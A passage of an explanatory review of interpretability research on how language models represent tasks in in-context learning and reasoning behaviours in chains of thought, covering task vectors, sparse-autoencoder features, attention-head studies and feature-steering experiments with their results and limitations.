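Given the text "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model will usually continue with "slow". The prompt never names the task, and many other words could follow "fast →", so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Its weights don't change as it does this. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt contains a few worked examples. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query, here "fast →". If the model infers the task by forming an internal state that represents "give the opposite", that state is a good candidate for an abstract feature, because it has to work for words that were not among the examples.

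### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), and Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), independently found that a single vector can carry a task from one prompt to another. Kharlapenko and colleagues compute this task vector by averaging the residual stream at one layer $l$ over the arrow tokens of many few-shot prompts:

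$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x^{(l,\,t_i)}$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the positions of the arrows. Adding $v$ to the residual stream at the arrow in "fast →" makes the model much more likely to answer "slow", even though the prompt contains no examples. The word pairs differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging mostly cancels them and keeps what the prompts have in common, which includes the arrows and the repetitive layout as well as the task.

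Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to know what a task vector is made of. They worked mainly with Gemma 1 2B, an open 18-layer Google model, and trained SAEs and transcoders for every layer. Their 23 tasks covered antonyms, plurals, verb forms, translation in six directions and facts such as a country's capital, plus three tasks that require picking one item from a short list. Task vectors had the most effect in the middle layers, and the team chose layer 12.

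### Why an SAE decomposes a task vector badly

In Gemma, the obvious method of passing the task vector through an SAE gave more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The reconstructed vector also worked noticeably less well than the original. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, a 2024 forum post on an earlier stage of the project, describes a worse result in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, where the SAE returned about 100 features and its reconstruction of the English-to-Spanish vector had almost no effect.

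An SAE is trained on single activations, but a task vector is an average of many. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1, and its direction is present with strength 3 in one prompt out of four and absent from the others. Its strength in the average is 0.75, so the encoder returns zero for it. A feature for repeated patterns stays above its threshold in the average, because every few-shot prompt would activate it.

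The researchers also tried inference-time optimisation, which skips the encoder and searches for a small set of features that add up to the vector. It could not keep the vector's effect with only a few features. The method is meant to reproduce the whole vector, including the parts that come from the layout. In some of the Phi-3 examples, about 30 of the features it would pick first were "dense", meaning active on a large share of all text.

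### Cleaning the vector

Their solution, task vector cleaning, keeps only the features that help the model do the task, instead of trying to reproduce the vector. It adjusts a list of feature weights, $\theta$, while the model and the SAE stay fixed.

1. Collect activations at the arrows of 16-shot prompts and run the SAE's encoder on them. The resulting feature values are the starting weights.
2. Decode $\theta$ into a vector $v_\theta$ and add it at the arrow in 24 zero-shot prompts.
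3. Compute the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

4. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and go back to step 2. Stop when the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 rounds.

The prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The second term is the L1 penalty from older SAEs, applied here to the weights, so a feature keeps a non-zero weight only if the weight reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty. On Gemma 1 2B, the procedure takes 100–200 rounds, or about 40 seconds.

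Across Gemma 1, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Phi-3, cleaning removed 50–80% of the vector's active features while preserving its effect on the loss. For most tasks in Gemma 1 2B, 5–15 features remained. The method failed in Phi-3 when the weights started at random values. In the same model, a vector cleaned on single English and Spanish words also had a lower loss than the original when translating whole sentences (14.68 against 18.125). So cleaning did more than fit the 24 training pairs, though both losses are high.

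### Execution features

Many of the remaining features were clearly related to the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues call them task-execution features, because in ordinary text they are most active on the token just before a task's answer. For example, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold". Another feature is active just before the English translation in phrases like "joie de vivre (joy of life)".

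The researchers tested these features individually by adding each one's direction at the arrow of zero-shot prompts. Most of the features that greatly improved one task did little for unrelated tasks. Tasks that translate from English were an understandable exception, since they shared one feature for switching into a foreign language. Their cleaned vectors also contained features that are active on foreign text and probably specify which language to use. Claude 3.5 Haiku's antonym features are similarly divided between operation and language.

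The main chart of these effects looks tidier than the raw results because the researchers rescaled the effects on each task to run from 0 to 1, set everything below 0.2 to zero and left out features that had little effect on any task. In the unprocessed version, each task vector generally has just a few features that clearly help with its own task, and the rest have much weaker and less specific effects.

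### Detection features

A second group of features, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-detection features, is active on the token that completes a task, such as "cold" in "hot → cold". The texts that most strongly activate the antonym detector include a nutrition label listing soluble and insoluble fibre, and a price forecast with short-term and long-term targets. Task-detection features are most useful for steering at layers 10 and 11, just before the execution features at layer 12.

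The two groups of features activate on almost entirely different kinds of token in the few-shot prompt. The table shows the share of each group's total activation that falls on each kind of token, averaged over tasks.

| Token | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
| Output ("cold") | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Input ("hot") | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| Line break between pairs | 0.54% | 0.01% |
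| Opening instruction | 0.00% | 0.0% |

This suggests that detection features mark each finished example with the task it illustrates, attention carries this information to the next arrow, and execution features there prepare the answer. To test the connection, the researchers took the strongest detection feature and the strongest execution feature for each task, ablated the detection feature's direction, and measured how much the execution feature weakened.

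For most tasks, ablating the detector feature substantially weakened the execution feature. Ablating the detector for one translation task also affected execution features for other translation tasks. The link was unusually weak for two tasks: naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. The researchers do not explain these exceptions, but their example texts suggest possible reasons. The profession detector seems to have split into narrower features, including one for words about journalism. In the passages shown for the "-ing" detector, the verb always follows "by", as in "by sending" or "by following", so the detector may respond to something closer to a two-word pattern than a grammatical category.

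The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during this test, so it doesn't capture any effect that detection features have on those patterns. Attribution graphs have the same limitation.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

A few strong features might still account for only a small part of in-context learning. To see how much they explain, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted a method that Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). It ranks features by their indirect effect on the output. Ablating thousands of features one by one would be slow, so the method estimates the effect from a gradient. For a feature with activation $a$ and an output measure $m$, setting the feature to zero changes $m$ by approximately

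$$\text{IE} \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The method needed two changes to work on few-shot prompts. The team combined a feature's effects over all tokens of the same kind, so one node in the circuit might be a feature on all the arrows, and another the same feature on all the outputs. They also scored the model on every pair except the first, instead of only on the last pair as in the original method. When only the last pair was scored, features that copy from earlier in a repetitive prompt tended to obscure the features that do the task.

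They then kept the highest-ranked nodes, set the others to zero and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remained. Circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6. When the researchers ablated nodes only in layers 11 and 12, about 10–60 nodes were enough for the same score. To break the behaviour in Gemma, they had to remove several hundred features, whereas Marks and colleagues had to remove only tens in their work. This suggests that many features in Gemma do overlapping work. The named detection and execution features are thus important parts of the mechanism, but much of it lies outside them.

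The circuits were also specific to their tasks. For each task, the researchers removed the most important nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then measured the damage to every other task. The damage was mostly confined to the original task, though it spread between translation tasks, and between naming a person's language and naming a place's language. This is better evidence of specificity than the steering chart, because removing parts that every few-shot prompt needs would have damaged all the tasks.

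### Whether the features represent tasks

Execution features seem to do more than detect arrows, although nearly 90% of their activity in few-shot prompts falls on arrows. The antonym feature is also active in prose without arrows, in phrases such as "tropical and temperate" or "both local and remote". All the tasks use the same arrow, so a feature that only detected arrows could hardly improve one task without affecting unrelated ones.

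In the prose examples, the feature could also be responding to a different surface pattern, since "and" joins two contrasting words in nearly all of them. These passages were chosen for high activation, so they can't show how often the feature is also active on "and" when no opposite follows, as in "hot and humid". The Phi-3 examples in the forum post are more varied. One feature from the antonym vector is active in "I run around the city, but I never move", and another in code that defines a list called "likes" followed by one called "hates". But these are separate features, so the examples don't show that any single feature responds to all these wordings.

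Some labels are also more specific than the evidence supports. The feature for turning a present-tense verb into the past tense was most active wherever a past-tense verb was likely to come next, whether or not the text contained the present-tense form. Similarly, the detector for the country-to-capital task was active on capitals in texts that did not mention the country. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* suggests that such features encode a broader instruction, such as "predict a past-tense verb". They may still be abstract, but they specify the kind of word to produce rather than the relation between input and output. Antonyms are a stronger case, because a word like "cold" is an opposite only in relation to another word, like "hot".

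A more serious concern is that cleaning selects features for the effect that the steering experiments then measure. The procedure searches for weights that reduce the prediction loss on zero-shot prompts, so the cleaned vector's success at reducing that loss is weak evidence of how the model normally works. Testing on new word pairs rules out memorisation, but the search may still have found an artificial way to produce the right answers. In the forum post, the team compares cleaning to fine-tuning, rates its faithfulness to the original behaviour as low and warns of a possible "interpretability illusion", in which a direction changes the output through a route that the model does not normally use. The vectors that the team collected from output tokens to find detection features usually did not work until they were cleaned, which adds to this concern.

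One experiment on Phi-3, however, suggests that a cleaned task vector, though artificial, can feed into the model's usual mechanism. The researchers cleaned a task vector at layer 4, where ordinary task vectors don't work, inserted it there and examined the resulting features at layer 18. These largely matched the features of an ordinary layer-18 task vector, and the task-related ones had more weight. The specificity results also hold up fairly well, because the cleaning loss does not reward a feature for having no effect on other tasks.

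The researchers also subtracted one feature at every arrow in prompts with 32 examples and measured the loss of accuracy. Subtracting some execution features lowered accuracy on the expected tasks, but the effects were much less confined to one task than when the features were added. Subtracting features with no particular link to a task also lowered accuracy considerably. The evidence that an execution feature can start a task is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model needs that feature to do it.

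The circuit analysis also covered only layers 10 to 17. The team left out earlier layers because they mostly process individual tokens and because the gradient estimates there were less accurate. These reasons are reasonable, but they limited the search to layers where abstract features were most likely to appear. The analysis therefore can't show how detection features arise from the words in the examples, or how much of the task the model has worked out before layer 10.

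The tasks are mostly word-to-word mappings that the model already knew from training. Kharlapenko and colleagues point out that discrete detection and execution features make sense only if the model picks a familiar task rather than learning a new one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, by Yang, Cho and Inoue, treats task recognition and task learning as separate components of in-context learning. The Gemma features are evidence about recognition, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a prompt defines a mapping that is new to the model.

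### A baseline from corrupted prompts

In the comments on the forum post, a reader asked for a stronger baseline. The researchers could average activations over corrupted prompts, which have the same format but random word pairs, and subtract this average from the task vector:

$$v_{\text{task}} - v_{\text{corrupted}}$$

A prompt such as "hot → chair, big → river, fast →" has the arrows and the repetition but no consistent task, so subtracting its activations should remove whatever comes from the layout. If the SAE then gave a short list of task features without any optimisation, the evidence for those features would no longer depend on minimising a loss. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) compared cleaning with the original task vector, the plain SAE reconstruction and two versions of inference-time optimisation, none of which isolates the effect of the format.

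### Copying or representing the task

Copying by attention heads is a simpler explanation of in-context learning, but it doesn't cover the usual few-shot test, where the correct answer does not appear anywhere in the prompt. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it and predicts that token again. If "hot → cold" appears early in a prompt and "hot →" comes up again, copying is enough to produce "cold". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed these heads as the main source of in-context learning.

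Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for each behaviour. For induction, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens, $r_1 \dots r_{50}$, and added up the attention that each token in the second copy paid to the token after its first occurrence:

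$$S_{I} = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

For task representations, they used corrupted prompts much like those that the reader had asked for, with the right inputs but shuffled answers. In each such prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced the output of one head $h$ with its average $\bar h$ over correct prompts for the task. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

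$$S_{FV} = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\, h := \bar h\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

Yin and Steinhardt call the highest-scoring heads function-vector heads, because Todd and colleagues call task vectors "function vectors". The format is the same with and without the replacement, so a head can't score well just by responding to arrows.

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still correlated, and a typical function-vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some heads that help represent the task.

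Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy no more than ablating random heads in models above a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads caused a large drop. The difference between these effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Adding the sum of the function-vector heads' average outputs to the model's activations on shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly every model.

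Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, came to a different conclusion with Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Ablating a small number of induction heads reduced performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks by up to about 32%, to nearly random levels. On language tasks, the ablated models did little better with examples than without them. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to the overlap between the two types of head. That is plausible, since induction heads also looked important in their own first ablations, which did not exclude the overlapping heads. But they did not test the two models that Crosbie and Shutova used. Recognising an abstract pattern may also depend on finding earlier matches in a way that giving an antonym does not.

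Another reason for the conflict is that the studies measured different things. The 2022 account used how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that in most models this measure depends more on induction heads, while few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads. Long texts repeat names and phrases, so copying helps a model predict later tokens even if it doesn't help identify a task.

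The two kinds of head may also share an origin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first and gradually lost them, and no head developed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning to copy is a step towards learning to represent tasks. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, which supports this, but some function-vector heads never showed much induction.

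This work provides independent evidence that models use an internal representation of the task, with a better control for format. Because it studies whole attention heads, it does not confirm that Kharlapenko and colleagues divided that representation into the right features in Gemma.

### What one vector cannot carry

Task vectors fail on some simple tasks that the same model can do from examples. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, combined a task with its reverse. For example, in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch each letter's case, so the right operation depends on the query. They compared ordinary ten-example prompts with task vectors in Llama-7B.

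| Task | Examples, one way | Task vector, one way | Examples, both ways | Task vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |

In the letter task, the vector usually led to the right letter, but about half the time it was in the wrong case. Some of the drop in translation performance is not due to task vectors, because the model also did worse with the full set of examples.

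Dong and colleagues explain the failures with a simplified transformer. They propose that a task vector acts as a single example, made by blending the real ones. In their simplified model, examples with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$ produce a prediction for a new input $x$ by multiplying it by a matrix proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. With one blended example, this becomes

$$W = y_{tv}\,x_{tv}^\top$$

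The output of $W$ points along $y_{tv}$ for every input. Suppose $W$ has to turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. Then $x$ and $y$ must both point along $y_{tv}$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $x = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks such a matrix can do are therefore copying and negation. Dong and colleagues match these with the two tasks in the table on which the vector did well, and treat antonyms as a kind of negation.

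Taken literally, the argument implies that a task vector could not turn 26 different letters into 26 different capitals, because every output would point the same way. But Llama-7B did this with 91% accuracy. The experiment is more convincing than the theory, and it fits the Gemma results, which suggest a simpler explanation. If execution features mostly specify what kind of word comes next, a fixed vector can specify "a capital letter" or "a small letter" but not a choice between them that depends on the query. The antonym task requires no such choice, because "give the opposite" applies in both directions.

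Accuracy improved slightly when Dong and colleagues inserted a different task vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt in Llama-13B, instead of one at the last arrow. With four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one at the last arrow and 72.5% with one at each arrow. The model evidently gets useful information from several places in the prompt, so a description of the state at the final arrow alone will miss some of it.

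Task vectors can also be unclear in much simpler models. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports noisy task vectors in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic problems such as linear regression. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, by Saglam, Hu and colleagues, builds a task vector from a weighted sum of attention heads and chooses the weights by gradient descent. As with cleaning, a vector optimised to produce a behaviour may work better than the one the model forms by itself.

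### Steering few-shot classification

If SAE features affect how a model uses examples, changing them should be able to improve its performance. Cho and Hockenmaier (2025) tried this in *Toward Efficient Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Steering for Improved In-Context Learning*, on tasks such as sorting news by topic and reviews by sentiment. Repeating the query in a prompt tends to improve accuracy, so they compared SAE features at the last token with and without the repetition, rather than looking for task features directly. They added features that were consistently stronger with the repetition to the steering vector and subtracted those that were consistently weaker, using at most five of each.

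They added this vector only at the label words in the examples, such as "Positive" or "Sports". This raised the score, which combines accuracy with a related measure called F1, by an average of 3.5 points across three models. Averaged over four datasets, the score rose from 76.5 to 80.0 in Gemma 2 9B, from 69.5 to 73.3 in Gemma 2 2B and from 74.0 to 77.2 in Llama 3 8B. Adding the same vector at every token helped less, with scores of 78.0, 72.0 and 75.5 respectively.

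The difference between these two methods is the most relevant result here, because only the vector's position changed. Label words are the outputs of the worked examples, the same kind of token on which Gemma's detection features are active. Both studies therefore suggest that the model stores information at these tokens and later uses it for the query.

The gains are weaker evidence that Cho and Hockenmaier chose meaningful features. They compared their method with unsteered prompts, prompts with a repeated query and steering at every token, but this does not show whether randomly chosen features would have helped as well. They also tuned the steering strength on a development set and allowed negative values, which would reverse the direction that was supposed to help. On multiple-choice science questions, where the labels are only the letters A to D, the gains were about 0.6 to 1.2 points.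 Cho and Hockenmaier suspect that steering works better when the label words have their own meaning.

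## Features that separate chains of thought from other text

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It can run to thousands of tokens, and the model may check a step, drop an approach or start again. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, is a well-known example. Most experiments use much smaller "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's output. Several groups report that these models have features for doubt, reflection or a change of approach.

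### Three ways to choose candidates

Some of these studies use dictionaries with 65,536 features, so the researchers need a quick way to make a shortlist. The simplest is contrast. For each feature $i$, it compares the average activation $\mu$ on reasoning text with the average on other text:

$$\Delta_i = \mu(i, D_{\text{reasoning}}) - \mu(i, D_{\text{other}})$$

Which features stand out depends heavily on the text used for comparison. If the reasoning text is mathematics and the comparison is ordinary web text, features for equations will rank highly too. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein keep the subject constant by giving Pythia models the same kind of mathematics problem with and without a chain of thought.

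Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, made a similar comparison in a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by letting it think or forcing its thinking section to stay empty. But they trained a separate SAE for each mode, so individual features can't be compared directly, and they ranked features by total activation, which favours features that are active nearly everywhere. Suppressing the three top features during thinking made the model's mathematical formatting worse. Suppressing one of the three also made the output longer and more repetitive, with more self-monitoring phrases. These are changes in style, format and length, and suppressing a feature for mathematical writing in general could also cause them.

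Selection by vocabulary keeps the features that are most active around a list of words typical of reasoning. Selection by decoder direction keeps the features that most strongly promote such words, regardless of when those features are active. The two methods can choose different features, because a feature that is active on "wait" need not make the model write "wait". Both can find features for the words themselves rather than for reasoning. Selection by contrast has the same problem, since many of the features that Ma and colleagues tested respond to a few inserted words.

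### ReasonScore

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for reasoning features. They studied layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, about 60% of the way through the model, using an SAE with 65,536 features. They trained the SAE on a billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from R1's reasoning.

Khamadeev and Galichin (2025), in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, built their word list by comparing R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems and looking for words that R1 used much more often. They removed words that are common in books and picked ten of the rest by hand. They give "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples.

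ReasonScore measures how far a feature concentrates its activity around this list, $R$. The set $D_R^W$ contains every token in a window from two tokens before a listed word to three tokens after it, and $D_{\neg R}^W$ contains all other tokens. The score is

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R^W)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R^W)}\, H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R}^W)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R}^W)}$$

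The first fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity near reasoning words, and the second is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ is the scaled entropy of the feature's activity over the ten words, and Galichin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7.

Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of the activity near reasoning words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten words, $H_i$ is 1 and the score is 0.3%. If it responds equally to two of them, $H_i$ is about 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.07%. If it responds only to "wait", $H_i$ is 0 and the score is −0.1%. The entropy term therefore excludes features that respond to only one listed word, but not a feature that detects the whole list, which would get the highest score of the three.

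Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens and kept the top 0.3% of features, about 200. They then read passages that activated each feature and looked at the tokens it promoted. They accepted a feature if its concept was reliably present when the feature was active, it was active in varied reasoning tasks, and it promoted tokens that made sense for reasoning. They sorted the 46 accepted features into uncertainty, exploration and reflection. The others were too ambiguous to classify with confidence.

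They also steered each of the 46 features at a range of positive and negative strengths and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to describe how the outputs changed. Its descriptions fell into groups such as "self-correction, backtracking" and "numerical accuracy, validation", with only five features in a mixed group. The effects of steering are a better basis for labeling a feature than activating passages alone. But a feature could be labeled "validation" because steering it makes the model write "let me double-check" more often, whether or not the model checks anything.

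### Accuracy and length under steering

If these features control reasoning, strengthening them might improve the model's answers. Galichin and colleagues added a feature's decoder direction during generation:

$$x' = x + 2 f_i^{\max}\, W_{\text{dec},i}$$

Here $f_i^{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in a sample of reasoning text, and the added amount was twice that value. They first tested all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least 0.5 points, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4.

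They took the nine best features, plus one that shortened the reasoning, and tested them on two more benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is measured on the majority answer among four responses, and length is in thousands of tokens.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
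|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 12.4 | 93.2% | 3.9 | 50.0% | 7.9 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 12.0 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 53.0% | 7.5 |
| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0% | 12.8 | 94.2% | 4.2 | 53.0% | 8.1 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 14.7 | 95.4% | 4.1 | 52.0% | 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14.1 | 94.0% | 4.7 | 51.0% | 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11.1 | 93.0% | 3.4 | 46.5% | 6.7 |

Khamadeev and Galichin report that strengthening the features made reasoning 13–20% longer and more accurate, but the two effects come mostly from different features. Feature 16778 lengthened reasoning on MATH-500 by 20.5% but raised accuracy by less than a point, while feature 61104 gave the largest accuracy gain on AIME and made reasoning slightly shorter. So the gains in accuracy don't seem to come simply from longer reasoning.

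The accuracy gains are hard to interpret. The improvement on AIME from 53.3% to 66.7% is four more problems out of 30. The researchers chose the features using MATH-500, so some of the gain on that benchmark is probably luck. GPQA is a fairer test, and six of the features in the full results beat the unsteered model on all three benchmarks. But all six comparisons share one unsteered baseline, so a low baseline would make every feature look helpful.

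The published results also compare the steered model only with the unsteered one. Without random features as a control, we can't know whether a large push in an arbitrary direction would have done as well on AIME. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) has a more suitable design. It steers a feature for conversational surprise in a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compares it with two groups of randomly chosen features, one of other conversational features and one of features less active in conversation. Comparing all three can separate the effect of this feature from the effects of conversational features generally and of steering itself.

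### Steering a chosen strategy

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a word-level control in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They wanted to make a model use one of five strategies on demand: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method, or exploring a hypothesis. They used a distilled Llama model and Qwen3-8B, with SAEs at the last layer.

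For each strategy, they chose a few keywords from examples of the model using it. The keywords for verification were "another", "example", "case" and "approach". They then computed how much every feature promotes every token:

$$L = W_{\text{dec}}^\top U$$

$U$ is the unembedding matrix, and row $i$ of $L$ contains feature $i$'s boost to each token in the vocabulary. A feature stayed on the shortlist if at least two of its ten most promoted tokens were keywords for the strategy, each with a boost above 0.1. This left 143 features in the Llama model and 357 in Qwen. Finally, they steered with each candidate on 50 past AIME responses and kept the one that most often produced the strategy.

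The test used 200 responses to AIME problems and 200 to GPQA questions. Three language models judged the next 512 tokens with and without steering, and steering counted as successful if at least two judges found more instances of the strategy with steering. Human annotators agreed with the judges in 82% of a sample. The table gives success rates averaged over both steered models and all five strategies.

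| Method | What it does | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Boosting | raises the logits of the keywords | 41% | 49% |
| Think Intervention | inserts a written instruction into the reasoning | 43% | 51% |
| Vector Steering | adds a direction that separates labelled examples of the strategy from other text | 62% | 72% |
| SAE feature | adds one feature's decoder direction | 76% | 87% |

The third method comes from *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), which reports that adding or subtracting such directions can change how much distilled R1 models backtrack or express uncertainty. An SAE feature did better in nearly every case, and computing its direction required no labelled examples.

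Because using the features worked much better than Logit Boosting, Fang and colleagues conclude that the features encode strategies at a deeper level than keywords. In one example, when "another" was boosted, the model wrote "let me check m=another value" and kept using the same method of checking, whereas with the SAE feature it proposed a new approach.

But the features are at the last layer, where there is very little computation left to influence. If $x$ is the activation after that layer and $s$ is the final rescaling, then steering with strength $\alpha$ gives the logits

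$$\frac{U^\top (x + \alpha f_i)}{s} = \frac{U^\top x + \alpha\, U^\top f_i}{s}$$

leaving aside the learned weights in the rescaling. The added term, $U^\top f_i$, is the feature's row of $L$. In other words, steering at this layer is itself a kind of logit boosting, only with a separate boost for every token in the vocabulary instead of one for a few keywords. The control shows that the full list of boosts works much better than the keywords alone. It does not show that the model enters a different internal state. Fang and colleagues also found that features from most layers after the 20th in Qwen3-8B controlled strategies well, and those features do have later layers to act through. A comparison with Logit Boosting would be more informative there.

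When they used ReasonScore to shortlist the same number of features, 33% of the selected features in the Llama model and 27% in Qwen could control a strategy, compared with 61% and 52% when they selected by decoder direction. Many features that are active around reasoning words evidently do little to produce the corresponding behaviour, at least at the last layer.

To see whether a change of strategy helps, Fang and colleagues collected wrong answers, added "wait" to the end of each one and steered the reasoning that followed. A small trained network chose among 15 features. In the Llama model, this corrected 33% of the wrong answers on MATH-500, compared with 21% when they added "wait" without steering. The improvement averaged 7 percentage points across both models and three benchmarks. These figures measure the correction of known errors, although Fang and colleagues call the improvement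 a gain in accuracy. The test doesn't show how often the same steering would turn a right answer into a wrong one. In a smaller test, subtracting the verification feature throughout AIME 2024 reduced instances of verification from 13 to 9 per response and shortened the reasoning by 14%. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem.

### Features for whole sentences

Reflection usually takes at least a sentence, and the same word can play different roles from one sentence to the next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, therefore trained SAEs on one activation per reasoning step. Their method, RISE, splits a chain of thought at line breaks and represents each step by the activation at its break. They used a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 500 mathematics problems and a dictionary of only 2,048 features.

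The SAE received no labels during training. Afterwards, GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or neither, and the researchers looked for the features most active on each kind. The decoder directions for reflection and backtracking formed fairly compact groups, which overlapped with each other more than with the rest. To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues compared them with labels from other language models and from a keyword search for phrases such as "wait", "make sure" and "another way". Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps, which suggests that the labels are reliable but also means that a keyword search could reproduce most of them.

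To steer the model, they averaged the directions specific to reflection into one vector, $w$, and changed the activation at the end of each step:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, w\,(w^\top h)$$

The product $w^\top h$ is the strength of the reflection direction in $h$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes that component, and a negative $\alpha$ increases it. On AIME 2025, the unsteered model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps. Removing the component reduced the average to 73.6, and subtracting 1.5 times the component reduced it to 58.6. Adding the same amounts raised it to 131.0 and 166.9. The vector also worked on science and logic questions, though the SAE had been trained only on mathematics.

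The amount of reflection changed steadily with the strength of the intervention, which is good evidence that the direction affects how often the model reflects. But these interventions were also made at the final layer, and only at the end of each step, so they directly affected the first token of the next step. A higher probability of "Wait" there could explain the extra reflection, because the model would then continue the sentence as it usually does. Zhang and colleagues compared opposite signs and several strengths, but report no random direction or keyword boost as a control.

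They also searched for features that make the model more certain of its next token. Steering with these features on AIME 2025 reduced reflection steps per response from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem, but 30 problems are too few to detect a modest effect. When they instead adjusted the mix of three such directions for each problem, accuracy rose by up to 4.66 points and the model used 13.69% fewer tokens.

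### Steering the full-size R1

Distilled models are much smaller than R1 and only imitate its writing. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs that the interpretability company trained on R1 itself, one on general reasoning and one on mathematics. The SAEs include features for backtracking and answering quickly.

Steering these features failed when it began at the first token of the chain of thought, and worked only when it began after a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought start with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that R1 processes this opening as though it were part of the prompt. The researchers support this interpretation with the unusually large activations they found near the end of the opening. In other models, such activations normally appear at the very start of a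 response.

Goodfire also found that increasing a feature's strength too far could make the output return to normal before it became incoherent. So a steering experiment in R1 may fail because the position or strength is wrong, even if the feature's label is right. These observations come from a few examples, such as steering a division feature while asking for 1024 times 2. Goodfire checked whether the response changed as expected and reported no benchmark scores or random controls.

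### What reasoning training adds

If these features reflect reasoning and not just its vocabulary, training a model to reason should affect them. To test this, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and then trained the SAE further on reasoning text, on activations from the distilled model, or on both. They counted a feature as present in the new SAE if one of its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's direction.

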